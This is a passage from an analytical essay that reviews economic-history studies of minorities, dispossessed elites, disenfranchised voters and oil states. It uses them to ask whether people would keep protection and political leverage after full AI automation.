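| Mughal emperors | Control of the provinces and their armies, then the revenues of Bengal in 1765 | Title, court, and from 1803 a pension | Until the rebellion of 1857 | The title helped the Company govern until rebels used it |
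| French nobility | Government of the countryside, from the seventeenth century | Dues, tax exemptions, high office | Until 1789 to 1793 | The crown protected privileges that peasants resented, until it ran out of money and authority |

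## Statistical studies of minorities and elites who lost one form of power

Economists have tried to measure how often people come to harm after losing one kind of influence, which five elites chosen with hindsight can't show. They compared hundreds of towns or thousands of families that differed in what they had lost. Some of their studies concern religious minorities who had little political or physical influence but did work that their neighbours needed. Others follow rich families that lost their wealth but kept their relatives, their education or their place in politics.

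### When Christians began to lend money

The Catholic Church forbade Christians to charge interest, but from 1215 it in effect let Jews lend at moderate rates. Moneylending became the main occupation of Jews in Germany. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants could lend at interest too. Luther disliked interest but made allowances for it, and Calvin defended it. Jews in Protestant cities now faced competition in moneylending, which Catholics still could not openly do.

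Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, used this split to test whether Jews became less safe once their neighbours could replace them. Their main sample has 1,298 German cities that had a Jewish community at some time between 1300 and 1800. For every city and century from 1300 to 1700, they recorded whether anyone killed or expelled Jews there, counting either as a pogrom. They compared the change in Protestant cities with the change in Catholic ones, which removes lasting differences between cities and any trend they all shared.

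Pogroms became rarer overall, but the chance of one in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The average chance across the whole sample was 13 per cent. Most of this shift occurred in cities with records of Jewish moneylending before the Reformation. Protestant and Catholic cities without such records hardly diverged. Among cities with lending records, the divergence was largest in those that lived mainly from trade, where the pogrom rate rose from about 30 to 40 per cent in Protestant cities and fell from about 40 to 10 per cent in Catholic ones.

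The main doubt is whether Protestant hostility came from competition or from the preaching of Luther, who late in life urged rulers to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out. Becker and Pascali answer that he called for expulsion everywhere, whatever work Jews did, so his preaching would not explain why the change was concentrated in lending cities. Calvin was friendlier to lending and less hostile to Jews, yet the shift was generally larger under Calvinist rulers than under Lutheran ones, though the difference was rarely statistically significant. Another weakness is that historians know most about Jewish communities that suffered pogroms, so a city where Jews lent money in peace may look in the records like one without Jewish lenders.

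Even before the Reformation, being useful gave Jews only weak protection. The Catholic trading cities that most needed Jewish lenders had a 40 per cent chance of a pogrom each century, three times the sample's average. Becker and Pascali attribute such high rates partly to the size of these cities, which had larger Jewish communities and better records. Their result is therefore about relative risk. Jews whom Christians could replace were in more danger than those they could not, although neither group was safe.

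### Why usefulness could fail in a crisis

The Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, studied the 124 western European towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and a surviving estimate of how many people died. Christians persecuted Jews in about half of these towns. Persecution was less likely in towns with higher death rates.

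Jedwab and colleagues explain this by two opposing reactions. Frightened people wanted a culprit, but a town that had lost half its inhabitants also needed anyone who could lend money or bring in trade. Among towns with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews were moneylenders or provided services to merchants. A high death rate protected Jews less in towns near places where Christians had earlier accused them of ritual murder, and in towns where the plague arrived around Epiphany or Easter, when Christians were more inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus.

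To test whether the death rate caused the difference, Jedwab and colleagues used the plague's route and timing. The plague entered Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and was deadlier in the places it reached early. A town's trade links with Messina and the month of its first infection therefore help predict its death rate, but should be largely unrelated to how its people felt about Jews. Estimates based on these predictors gave the same result.

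The sample is small, however, and survivors in a devastated town may have been too few or too ill to organise a massacre. That would link high death rates to fewer persecutions even if nobody valued the Jews' work, although it would not explain why moneylending made a difference. In some towns, including Strasbourg, Christians killed the Jews before the plague arrived, so the local death toll can't have influenced them.

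Being useful to a ruler could be dangerous. Finley and Koyama (2018), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, found that persecutions in the Holy Roman Empire were more intense in communities under bishops, archbishops and imperial free cities than in those under the emperor. They suggest that rival authorities were competing for the income from Jewish moneylending, which left Jews more exposed in a crisis. Jews often paid rulers special taxes for protection, and Becker and Pascali point out that this gave rulers a reason to permit occasional attacks, since frightened people would pay more to be protected.

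Becker and Pascali describe a study by Grosfeld and colleagues of pogroms in the part of the Russian Empire where Jews had to live. Violence broke out in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade, when crop failures coincided with political turmoil. A farmer who hopes to borrow again next spring has a reason to protect the lender, but if his harvest has failed and the government looks weak, he may care more about getting rid of the debt.

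### Trading ports that stayed peaceful

Some trading minorities live in peace for centuries, while others, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, suffer repeated attacks. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, explains the difference with a model of a town where locals live beside outsiders who could more easily move away. In each period, people decide whether to stay, whether to produce anything and whether to attack someone they meet. A strong local who attacks a competitor can take his property and end the competition by driving him out of town. But if the outsider sells something that makes the local's own work more valuable, driving him out reduces the local's income in every later period.

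In Jha's account, usefulness protects a minority over the long run under four conditions:

- **Complementing:** the minority's service makes other people's work more valuable and does not compete with it.
- **Hard to copy or seize:** nobody can cheaply learn to provide the service or take it by force.
- **Shared gains:** enough of the profit reaches the majority that robbing the minority is not worthwhile.
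- **A way out:** the minority can leave. The podcast page *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict* adds the option of stopping work.

Muslim traders in India's ports met all four conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, and non-Muslims could not enter the city. No Hindu merchant could steal or copy a trading network of that size. But any Muslim could join the trade, so the traders competed and local people got better prices. A trader with contacts in Arabia could also take his business to another port.

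Jha identified the medieval ports from travellers' accounts and official gazetteers, and counted Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade. Allowing for differences in geography, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as other towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. From 1950 to 1995, they still had only about half as many riots as similar towns.

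Several comparisons suggest that this particular kind of trade mattered. Thirteen of the medieval ports had silted up by 1901 but were about as peaceful as the rest, so continuing sea trade can't explain the peace. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns on inland routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim network by carrying goods in short relays, had more riots than average. Towns with Mughal mints, where Hindus and Muslims had competed for the court's patronage, also had more riots than average.

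Muslim traders might have chosen places where people were already tolerant. To test this, Jha used natural harbours, which determined where medieval ships could shelter but should not have affected local attitudes. These estimates also suggest that medieval ports were more peaceful, but most of the estimates of whether a town had any riot are too imprecise to rule out no effect. A simple count of towns is also weaker evidence. Six of the 59 medieval ports had a riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with nine of the 53 harbour towns that never became medieval ports. Newspapers and officials probably missed riots in small towns, so Jha's main estimates use only the 248 towns with complete data.

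Political competition could partly replace usefulness in protecting Muslims. In independent India, towns had fewer riots in years when more parties were competing for power in their state, because politicians then had more reason to want Muslim votes. The ports' advantage was greatest just before elections in states with little party competition, which suggests that usefulness protected Muslims most when politicians did not need their votes.

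### Which conditions human work would still meet beside AI

The ports were still peaceful two centuries after the Muslims lost their advantage in shipping. Jha attributes this to institutions that the traders and their neighbours had built, such as joint businesses, charities and guilds. The long peace may offer only limited encouragement to people whose work is about to lose its value, because some of these institutions worked by keeping Muslims in trades that complemented those of Hindus. In 2005, Muslims were about 18 per cent of the population in the medieval ports he studied but nearly 40 per cent of small traders.

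The Bohras, a Muslim trading community centred for long periods on the port of Surat, organised this deliberately. One member recalled that his brother, who ran a failing hardware shop in Mombasa, wrote to the community's leader for permission to sell food instead. The leader told him to stay in hardware, and he obeyed. Under full automation, a leader would have no such trades to assign, because machines would already do all of them at least as cheaply as people. The Bohras' clinics and disaster relief, which also help non-Bohras, would be easier to keep, as long as someone paid for them.

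Human work still complements AI in many jobs. A radiologist who checks an AI system's readings makes them more valuable if she catches errors that it misses. Once the system makes fewer errors alone than with her help, her checking makes the readings worse. If the same happened in other jobs, people would complement machines only where customers specifically wanted a person. Sports fans watch human runners although cars are faster, and some patients will probably want a human nurse even if robots are very good.

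Skill is also becoming easy to copy. Even in Jha's history, it protected minorities only until others acquired it. Spain expelled its Jews in the fifteenth century partly because converts from Judaism to Christianity could by then do the administrative work that rulers had relied on Jews to do. Each replacement used to need years of training, but once developers have trained an AI system to do a job, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. They may have trained it on the workers' own reports, code and recorded calls.

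Being human is harder to copy, so nurses and runners might still offer something that machines could not replace or seize. But demand for their work comes from other people, who need an income to pay for it. If a thousand people owned all the world's AI, they might want human doctors, musicians and friends, but they could employ only a small fraction of humanity. AI systems that controlled their own resources might have no demand for human work.

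The remaining conditions would also be hard to meet. If billions of people competed to provide company, the gains would be shared widely, but each person would earn little. Today an engineer whose country neglects her can move to one that needs engineers. If every country had automated engineering, she would have nowhere better to go, and nobody would lose anything if she stopped working. Owning land, machines or savings would not solve the problem because, according to Jha, a stronger group can seize them.

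The historical comparison has limits. Riots and expulsions are violence by people living nearby, so these studies can't show whether a government would quietly let people whose work nobody needed become poor. Medieval Jews and Muslim traders were also small minorities, while full automation would leave almost everyone's work unneeded. Those people would have the advantage of numbers but few sympathetic outsiders to help them.

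### Families that lost their wealth

The end of slavery in the United States destroyed a huge amount of private wealth, because the law had treated people as property that their owners could sell or borrow against. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900 and their grandsons completely by 1940.

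The estimates in *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* changed somewhat between versions, but in all of them the loss was temporary. In an earlier version, the sons had already recovered by 1880, judging by indirect measures of income and wealth. In another, Ager and colleagues reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation by 1940.

A larger limitation is that recovery here means catching up with the sons of other white Southerners who had been just as rich before the war. Those families had also lived through the Confederacy's defeat and the destruction that came with it, so the comparison can't show whether the former slaveholders as a class regained their old position. It does show that losing one kind of asset did not put families at a lasting disadvantage when they had kept everything else their peers had.

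China's Communist revolution of the 1950s dispossessed landlords, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 was meant to stop educated families from passing on their advantages. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines newly digitised archives with modern household surveys and the census to trace these families' descendants. Almost half a century after the revolutions, people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned 16 per cent more than people from other households (17 per cent in the paper's first version, *Persistence through Revolutions*) and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling.

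Guangyu Huang is an extreme case. According to NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, a summary of the research, his grandfather was a rich landlord in Guangdong who lost most of his property in the revolution. His father had no formal education and barely made a living extracting persimmon oil. Huang collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and founded GOME Electronics, which made him one of the richest men in China.

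A gap of 16 per cent is much smaller than that story suggests. It would leave most descendants of the elite far from rich, and it does not show that they regained their grandparents' power. It may also misstate how far elite families recovered, because surveys taken in China leave out families that fled abroad or died without descendants. Elite and ordinary families could differ in other ways, such as where they lived. The American comparison is stronger in this respect because it matches families that began with the same total wealth.

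### What the families used to recover

The families in both countries regained some of their position through things nobody had confiscated, but the researchers disagree about which ones mattered. Ager and colleagues think skills and entrepreneurship were less central than marriage and connections to other elite families. In the earlier version of their paper, they also mention white-collar jobs and access to credit, but in the published version they say only that networks may have helped. Alesina and colleagues find evidence that families benefited both from the knowledge, skills and values that parents passed on at home and from the help of relatives.

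| Route | Former slaveholders' families | China's former elite | What the route requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Marriage into other elite families; perhaps jobs and loans | Ties between relatives that survived the revolutions | Relatives or friends with something to give |
| Skills | Apparently less central | Knowledge from home and more schooling | Someone who will pay for skill |
| Values | Entrepreneurship apparently less central | Attitudes that help people build wealth | An income to save or invest |
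| Political power | No estimate, because the comparison families had it too | Lost to the Communist Party | A state that favours the group |

Political power is the hardest route to assess. White Southerners regained control of their state governments within a generation, while Black Americans lost the vote. This probably helped the former slaveholders, for example by keeping wages low. Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* also cites a credit system that favoured white families under Jim Crow, the South's regime of racial segregation. But white families who had owned few slaves had the same advantages, so comparing them with the former slaveholders can't measure how much those advantages mattered. Recovery through networks may have depended on a friendly government in ways the estimates do not capture.

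The Chinese families recovered without a friendly state, which makes skills and values look more important. But their advantage largely disappeared during the revolutions, when the government closed universities and suppressed private business. It reappeared after the reforms of the late 1970s, when students could again compete for university places and skilled people could earn more than others. This timing suggests that what parents taught their children raised their earnings only once somebody would pay for it. The same explanation fits the samurai, whose education kept its value because Japan's new government and businesses needed educated men.

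Wages help a ruined family catch up even if they are the same for everyone. Suppose two families each have 100, and one of them loses 90. Both earn 5 per cent a year on their capital and reinvest it all, and each also saves 10 a year from wages. After t years, a family that started with K has

K × 1.05<sup>t</sup> + 200 × (1.05<sup>t</sup> − 1)

where the second term is the accumulated savings from wages. After 40 years, the ruined family has about two-thirds as much as the other one. Without wages, only the first term remains, and the ruined family still has one-tenth as much after 40 years or 400. Good financial habits would help it only if the other family spent more of its income or invested less well.

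Networks do not depend on the price of skill in the same way, so a ruined family with rich cousins could still get a loan or marry into money after full automation. But the people in both studies recovered in societies where others had kept wealth or were creating it. If the retired woman lost her savings today, her grandchildren could rebuild them by working, or one might marry someone well off. If almost everyone had lost both wages and capital, most people's relatives would have nothing to lend, and only a few people could marry into the families that still had money.

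## What changes when people gain or lose votes, or stop paying taxes

After the Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, but most had lost it by the early twentieth century. Black men and women regained it in 1965. Economists have used these changes, along with the extension of the vote to women, to estimate what political influence does for people who have little other influence.

### How the South took the vote away

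During Reconstruction, when federal troops occupied the South, freed slaves voted in large numbers. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, reports that 75 per cent of eligible Black men in Louisiana and 78 per cent in South Carolina still voted in 1876. Republican officials taxed property to pay for public schools, a responsibility Southern states had never before accepted.

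*Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) uses the locations of troops and of the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency that helped former slaves, to measure how firmly the government enforced civil rights in each place. Black people advanced further where enforcement was firmer, and kept that advantage until at least the early twentieth century, though the gains were smaller in cotton-plantation areas. The study suggests that Black votes raised local property taxes, which paid for Black children's schooling. But the army did not choose its posts at random, so the places with firmer enforcement may have differed in other ways too.

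The troops left in the 1870s, and the Democrats, then the party of the white elite, returned to power through white violence and electoral fraud. Their opponents still won a third to half of the vote for governor in the 1880s. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven states passed laws that made voting harder. A poll tax cost no more than $2, but sharecroppers had little cash. They often had to pay six to nine months before the election, and in some states they also owed the tax for every earlier year. Literacy tests usually required a voter to read a passage of the state or national constitution.

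Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders from 1870 to 1920. Two such counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but one might get a poll tax years before the other. He estimated what changed with each additional law:

| Outcome | Change with one more poll tax or literacy test |
|---|---|
| Turnout for president | Down 8 to 12% |
| Turnout for governor | Down 20 to 22% |
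| Teachers per Black child | Down 10 to 23% |
| Teachers per white child | No clear change |
| Black population | Down about 4% |
| Farm value per acre | Up about 3.5% |

Naidu found that turnout in counties about to get a law was not already falling relative to the county across the border, but dropped by about a quarter immediately afterwards. So the formal right to vote had still been partly effective before the laws. Some historians had thought that the laws merely confirmed what violence had already achieved, and Acemoglu and Robinson took a similar view in their work on captured democracy.

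Naidu also estimates that losing the vote was equivalent to Black workers losing at least 15 per cent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 per cent. To estimate the workers' loss, he worked out how large a fall in income would have driven away the same number of people. For example, if the Black population falls by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in its income, a 4 per cent exodus is equivalent to a 20 per cent loss of income. His estimates range from 15 to 41 per cent, depending heavily on that ratio. He did not observe this loss in anyone's pay, and in his model wages even rise a little as workers leave.

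The estimates for land and migration are the least certain. When Naidu studied all Southern counties instead of border pairs, the rise in land values was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, and the Black share of the population did not fall. He thinks border pairs control better for local conditions. But they could exaggerate the differences if Black families moved just across the border, although he got similar results using counties further from it. States may also have passed other discriminatory laws at the same time. Controlling for secret ballots and property requirements made the estimated effect on Black schools smaller and less certain.

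Black schools lost teachers but did not disappear, partly because landowners still needed workers. Naidu cites research by Robert Margo showing that Black families moved in search of better schools, which pushed counties to provide some education for people who could no longer vote. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that withdrawing the remaining schooling would drive many Black people away and cause "a complication of the labor problem". Being needed as workers gave Black people some of the influence they had lost with the vote. If nobody had needed their work, losing the vote could have harmed them much more.

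But that need did not protect Black men's votes. Landowners depended on Black labour, yet they gained when Black men stopped voting, because they paid less tax and faced fewer obstacles to laws that kept wages low and made it harder for workers to leave. This counts against the idea that people keep political power as long as they are needed.

### What the Voting Rights Act brought

Congress restored Black Southerners' ability to vote with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which banned literacy tests in Southern states. By 1967, more than half of eligible Black people were registered in every Southern state, including Mississippi, where fewer than 8 per cent had been registered just before the Act.

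Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether more public money went to places where more people gained the vote. Seven Southern states had used literacy tests until the Voting Rights Act. Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas had not, though they shared the history of slavery and exclusion. The study compares years before and after the Act, states with and without a test, and counties with more and fewer Black residents, a design the published version calls a triple difference. If votes bring money, state grants should have grown fastest in the heavily Black counties of the seven states.

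In the average county of those states, where 29 per cent of residents were Black, grants per person grew over about twenty years by 12.4 per cent more than in a comparison county with the same Black share. Turnout in presidential elections grew by 13.3 per cent more, so the money rose almost in proportion to the votes. Most of the growth in the number of Black officials came about two decades after the Act, so white politicians must have directed much of the money.

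Black voters could benefit without being a majority, since a politician can improve roads and schools for several groups at once. Wright (2020) reports in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South* that the Voting Rights Act also brought economic gains for white Southerners and led to twenty-five years of two-party competition, in which Black and white Democrats formed strong coalitions.

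Cascio and Washington could not see who received the money within each county. Nearly three-quarters of state grants paid for education, and a county might have spent the increase on white children. But they cite case studies of towns such as Tuskegee, Alabama, where paving, rubbish collection and policing improved in Black neighbourhoods. Courts were also desegregating schools in these years, which brought extra state funding, but allowing for this hardly changed the estimates. The data on grants cover only two years before the Act, 1957 and 1962, so it is hard to be sure that grants had been changing in the same way in both groups of states.

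### Women's votes and children's lives

American women gained the vote state by state from 1869, until the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) compared the dates of these laws with changes in public spending and child deaths. After women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose suddenly and funded door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year across the country. The decline was limited to deaths from infectious diseases that hygiene could prevent, so growing prosperity is an unlikely explanation.

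A state with many reformers might have adopted both women's suffrage and better public health. In an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), Miller found no unusual change in child mortality just before the suffrage laws. The effects were also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in states where the Nineteenth Amendment imposed it. These results make a common cause less likely, but the tests may have missed one, since Moehling and Thomasson (2020), in *Votes For Women*, conclude that no single theory explains why American women got the vote. They also note that state barriers kept many Black women from voting until 1965.

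Other researchers have found benefits beyond hygiene. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav found that women's suffrage led to much more schooling for disadvantaged children, according to the American Economic Association's *Enfranchisement and education* (2021). The first antibiotics, which could treat infections after childbirth, arrived in 1937. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues found that maternal deaths then fell further in states where women had gained the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment, perhaps because a longer history of women's participation had made people more willing to accept the treatment.

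Politicians responded before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which provided more than $1 million a year for the health of mothers and young children. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly out of fear of being punished at the polls. But *A Century of the American Woman Voter* (Cascio and Shenhav, 2020) found that in their first years as voters, women turned out at much lower rates than men and split their votes between the parties in much the same way. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929. Women's influence had come partly from how politicians expected them to vote, and it probably weakened once politicians learned that women did not vote as a bloc.

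The children who survived could not vote, but they benefited because new voters cared about them. Women had also gained without the vote when all-male legislatures gave wives greater rights over property, divorce and child custody during the nineteenth century. People without political influence can therefore still gain if somebody who has it takes their side.

### Voters whom others still needed

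In all three cases, the law changed who could vote, but the same people kept working. Black Southerners farmed land that others owned, and most married women did unpaid work that their families depended on. The estimates therefore measure what a vote adds for people whose labour others still need, and cannot directly show what a vote would be worth to people whose labour is no longer needed.

The vote of someone who doesn't work might be worth just as much as a worker's. A candidate who needs one more vote to win gains as much from a pensioner's as from a farmhand's. But elections help people only if officials accept the result, and in the South this protection failed. The Fifteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying the vote on grounds of race, was in the constitution throughout the decades of exclusion. Naidu describes federal prosecutions for electoral fraud and violence continuing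 into the 1890s. Then a bill for closer supervision of elections failed in 1890, and Congress repealed the enforcement laws in 1894. Northern Republicans had become more interested in economic issues and foreign policy, and no longer fought for Black voters. The amendment had little force until a later federal government chose to act on it.

### Governments that do not need taxes

Full automation would also end most people's role as taxpayers, because much of the tax they pay comes out of wages. According to a long-standing theory, this would make governments less responsive. In early modern Europe, rulers needed money for wars, but their subjects could hide wealth or refuse to pay, so rulers gave taxpayers a say in government in exchange for more revenue. A ruler with enough income from another source doesn't need to make that exchange, which is why *The Intelligence Curse* compares future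 AI revenue to oil.

Oil can help a ruler in other ways, such as by paying for police and rewarding supporters. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. But oil might not be the cause, because a dictatorship that drives away other industries will end up depending on oil even if oil did nothing to create the dictatorship.

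In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to remove this problem by comparing countries with themselves at different times between 1800 and 2006. This accounts for lasting differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They found no systematic tendency for natural resources to make countries more authoritarian.

Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil changed during the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Many governments took over their countries' oil industries that decade, just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after these changes. If they are right, the long period Haber and Menaldo studied mixes decades when oil made rulers rich with many more when it did not.

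The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Oil may help existing dictatorships survive without making the average country less democratic or destroying democracies that already work. The claim about dictatorships has the best support, at least for recent decades. None of this evidence shows that the government of an established democracy will stop listening to voters once it has another source of income.

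The timing of the change matters for AI because it suggests that a resource strengthens a government only when the government gets the money. In Leonard Wossnig's simulation, a foreign company took the surplus from AI out of the country as a licence fee. Like an oil state before the 1970s, a government in that position would gain little independence from its citizens, though it might also have few taxes left to collect from them. A government that owned or heavily taxed its AI industry would be more tempted to ignore its citizens.

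### Testing the link between taxes and political demands

Studies of whole countries can't separate the effect of taxes from everything else that oil changes. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) uses an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent property tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods among the city's 356. Collectors registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house wall and asked for payment. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did.

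The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. The share of people who attended a public meeting with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government also rose, from roughly 16 to 21 per cent, even though taking part cost the average participant about as much as their household earned in a day. Weigel found no sign that the effect faded over the following months.

People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who had not. People the state had registered were more likely to take part, including many who had paid nothing. At the meetings, people asked why they should pay when the government was doing nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods. They appeared to be bargaining with taxes they had not yet paid. The visits may also have persuaded some people that the government was capable enough to be worth talking to.

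Weigel measured what citizens demanded, which is different from what the government then did for them. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in developing countries, also points out that many residents were being asked to pay for the first time. People might stop responding this way as they got used to paying. The experiment also tested introducing a tax, whereas automation would end one. Citizens who have spent decades bargaining with their government might keep their meetings, political parties and expectations after they stop paying, or might slowly lose interest.

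Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, came closer to this question by comparing taxes with windfalls. She worked with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Indonesia that has oil and depends heavily on money from the central government. Some paid a simulated tax in an exercise and learned what share of the district's revenue came from taxes. The others paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls.

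The people who had paid the simulated tax were more willing to monitor the district government and to withdraw support from its leader, apparently because they felt greater ownership of the budget. But there was little evidence that they were more willing to take part in politics. The windfall group was less interested in finding out what the government did, but no more tolerant of waste. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that other researchers reproduced seven of eight claims using Paler's data and code.

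A brief exercise can't reproduce a lifetime without taxes. Still, Paler's results suggest that people who live on payments from AI revenue might be just as angry about corruption as taxpayers are, but less likely to notice it. A free press and public accounts could partly make up for this if enough people still read them.

Governments also do not always cut taxes when they find other money. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them revenue from natural resources. The districts that received this revenue spent more but did not lower local taxes. A government that wanted to preserve the habit of bargaining with taxpayers could therefore keep a small tax on everyone, even when it no longer needed the money. But such a tax might keep people interested in politics without giving them leverage,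 because refusing to pay it would no longer threaten the budget.

### Norway before and after oil

Norway has both a large oil income and one of the world's strongest democracies. It adopted a constitution in 1814, its governments answered to parliament from 1884, and nearly all men and women could vote by 1913. When companies found the first major oilfield in Norwegian waters in 1969, the country already had strong unions, competing parties, independent courts and officials who knew how to tax a business.

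The Norwegian state now takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and puts its oil revenue in a fund that invests abroad. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule that limits average withdrawals to the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year. Voters can read the fund's accounts and vote out a government that misuses it.

A windfall strengthens whoever already controls the state, which fits the evidence on dictatorships. When oil money arrived, voters controlled the state in Norway, which had well-established parties and courts, while ruling families controlled the Gulf monarchies. Many citizens of Qatar live very comfortably, but they can't vote out the emir if he cuts their benefits. If AI income works like oil income, people have much more to gain from securing their political rights before wages shrink than afterwards.

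Norway is still weak evidence about life after full automation. Most Norwegian adults of working age have jobs, and the fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. In 2025 the fund was worth roughly 20 trillion kroner, or 3.6 million for each of the country's 5.6 million people. A 3 per cent return on that would be about 107,000 kroner per person a year, well under a fifth of an average full-time salary. The Norwegian state therefore depends on its people's work and taxes, so its record doesn't show how it would treat them if it didn't.

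Countries that have competitive elections can also lose them. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 even though it was already a major oil producer, and it kept competitive elections for about four decades. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, and his successor Nicolás Maduro then weakened the courts, the press and the electoral authorities. The American South is another warning against assuming that a right will last because it was established first. Black men there had a constitutional right to vote before the states found ways to take it from them.

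So acting early requires more than writing rights into law. Norway's voters also had organisations that could use those rights and officials who were used to obeying them. People can build such organisations more easily while they can still strike or withhold taxes, though this does not guarantee that later governments will honour the rights.

### Pensioners as voters without work

Retired people in rich democracies show more directly that voters can win benefits without offering their labour. Under Britain's "triple lock", governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. They suspended the earnings part once, in 2022, but both main parties have kept the policy despite its cost and criticism from people of various political views.

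In 2024 Britain's new Labour government, which had a huge majority, took the winter fuel payment away from most pensioners, about 10 million people. The payment is worth a few hundred pounds a year to each household. After a public outcry and poor results in local elections, the government restored it in 2025 for roughly three-quarters of pensioners. Politicians feared losing the votes of pensioners, their relatives and others who sympathised with them, rather than pensioners' work.

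Older people are also more likely to vote than younger people. According to the US Census Bureau, 76 per cent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. This higher turnout makes cutting pensions politically risky, which would give people without work a good reason to keep voting after automation.

Greek voters could not stop pension cuts by changing governments. After 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions to meet the terms of loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Voters replaced the government several times, but the new ministers needed the same loans. If the income from AI went to foreign owners whom the state could not tax, voters might keep complete control of a government that had too little to give them.

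Pensioners have allies that people might lack after full automation. Workers accept taxes for pensions partly because they expect to retire, and because they would otherwise have to support their own parents. Most pensioners have also worked, and many people feel that pensioners have earned their income. They might not feel that way about a 20-year-old who had never had a job. But after full automation, the people receiving public payments would make up most of the electorate.

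A majority supported by taxes on the owners of AI would have more power in elections, but the owners would have a stronger reason to escape them. Southern landowners gained about 12 per cent when Black men lost the vote. Suppose a thousand owners received all of a country's income and voters taxed half of it to support everyone else. The owners could double what they kept by making elections meaningless.

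Owners would be less tempted if voters asked for less, or if the economy grew so much that a tiny share of it could support everyone. Many owners might willingly give up that much for peace and a good conscience. But voters who accepted so little to keep the owners content would be relying more on the owners' tolerance than on their own votes.

People can probably keep political influence for a while after the economy stops needing their work, and perhaps for a long time, if three conditions hold: parties compete for every group's votes, the state can collect income from AI, and those who enforce election results do not answer to people who would gain by ignoring the results. Pensioners are good evidence that the first condition helps, and Greece is good evidence for the second. The South shows why the third matters. No case here includes a whole electorate whose work had become unnecessary.

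## Whether rulers still need people to use force

A government that loses an election leaves office because the people who could keep it in power won't. Until now, those people have been soldiers and police officers, the officials who pass on orders, and the workers who run the trains and power stations. A president who wanted to ignore the result would need many thousands of them to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay orders, and workers can strike.

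Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that the state needs. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to coordinate. Soviet citizens were literate and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every means of communication.

Borretti argues that even full employment would not preserve people's leverage. If machines did the manufacturing, transport and fighting, people might still find jobs as therapists, tailors or craft brewers, but a state could easily survive a strike by people in those jobs. Borretti admits that the argument is hard to falsify. France is mostly a service economy, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse it, so everyone else's leverage may depend on a few truck drivers and dock workers. Democracies could then seem healthy until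 machines replaced the last of these workers. Armies provide a partial test, because technology has already changed how many soldiers states need.

### How many soldiers states have needed

Before railways, large armies mostly ate what they could find nearby. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured how much railways changed this, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are the averages for years when the countries were at war:

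| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

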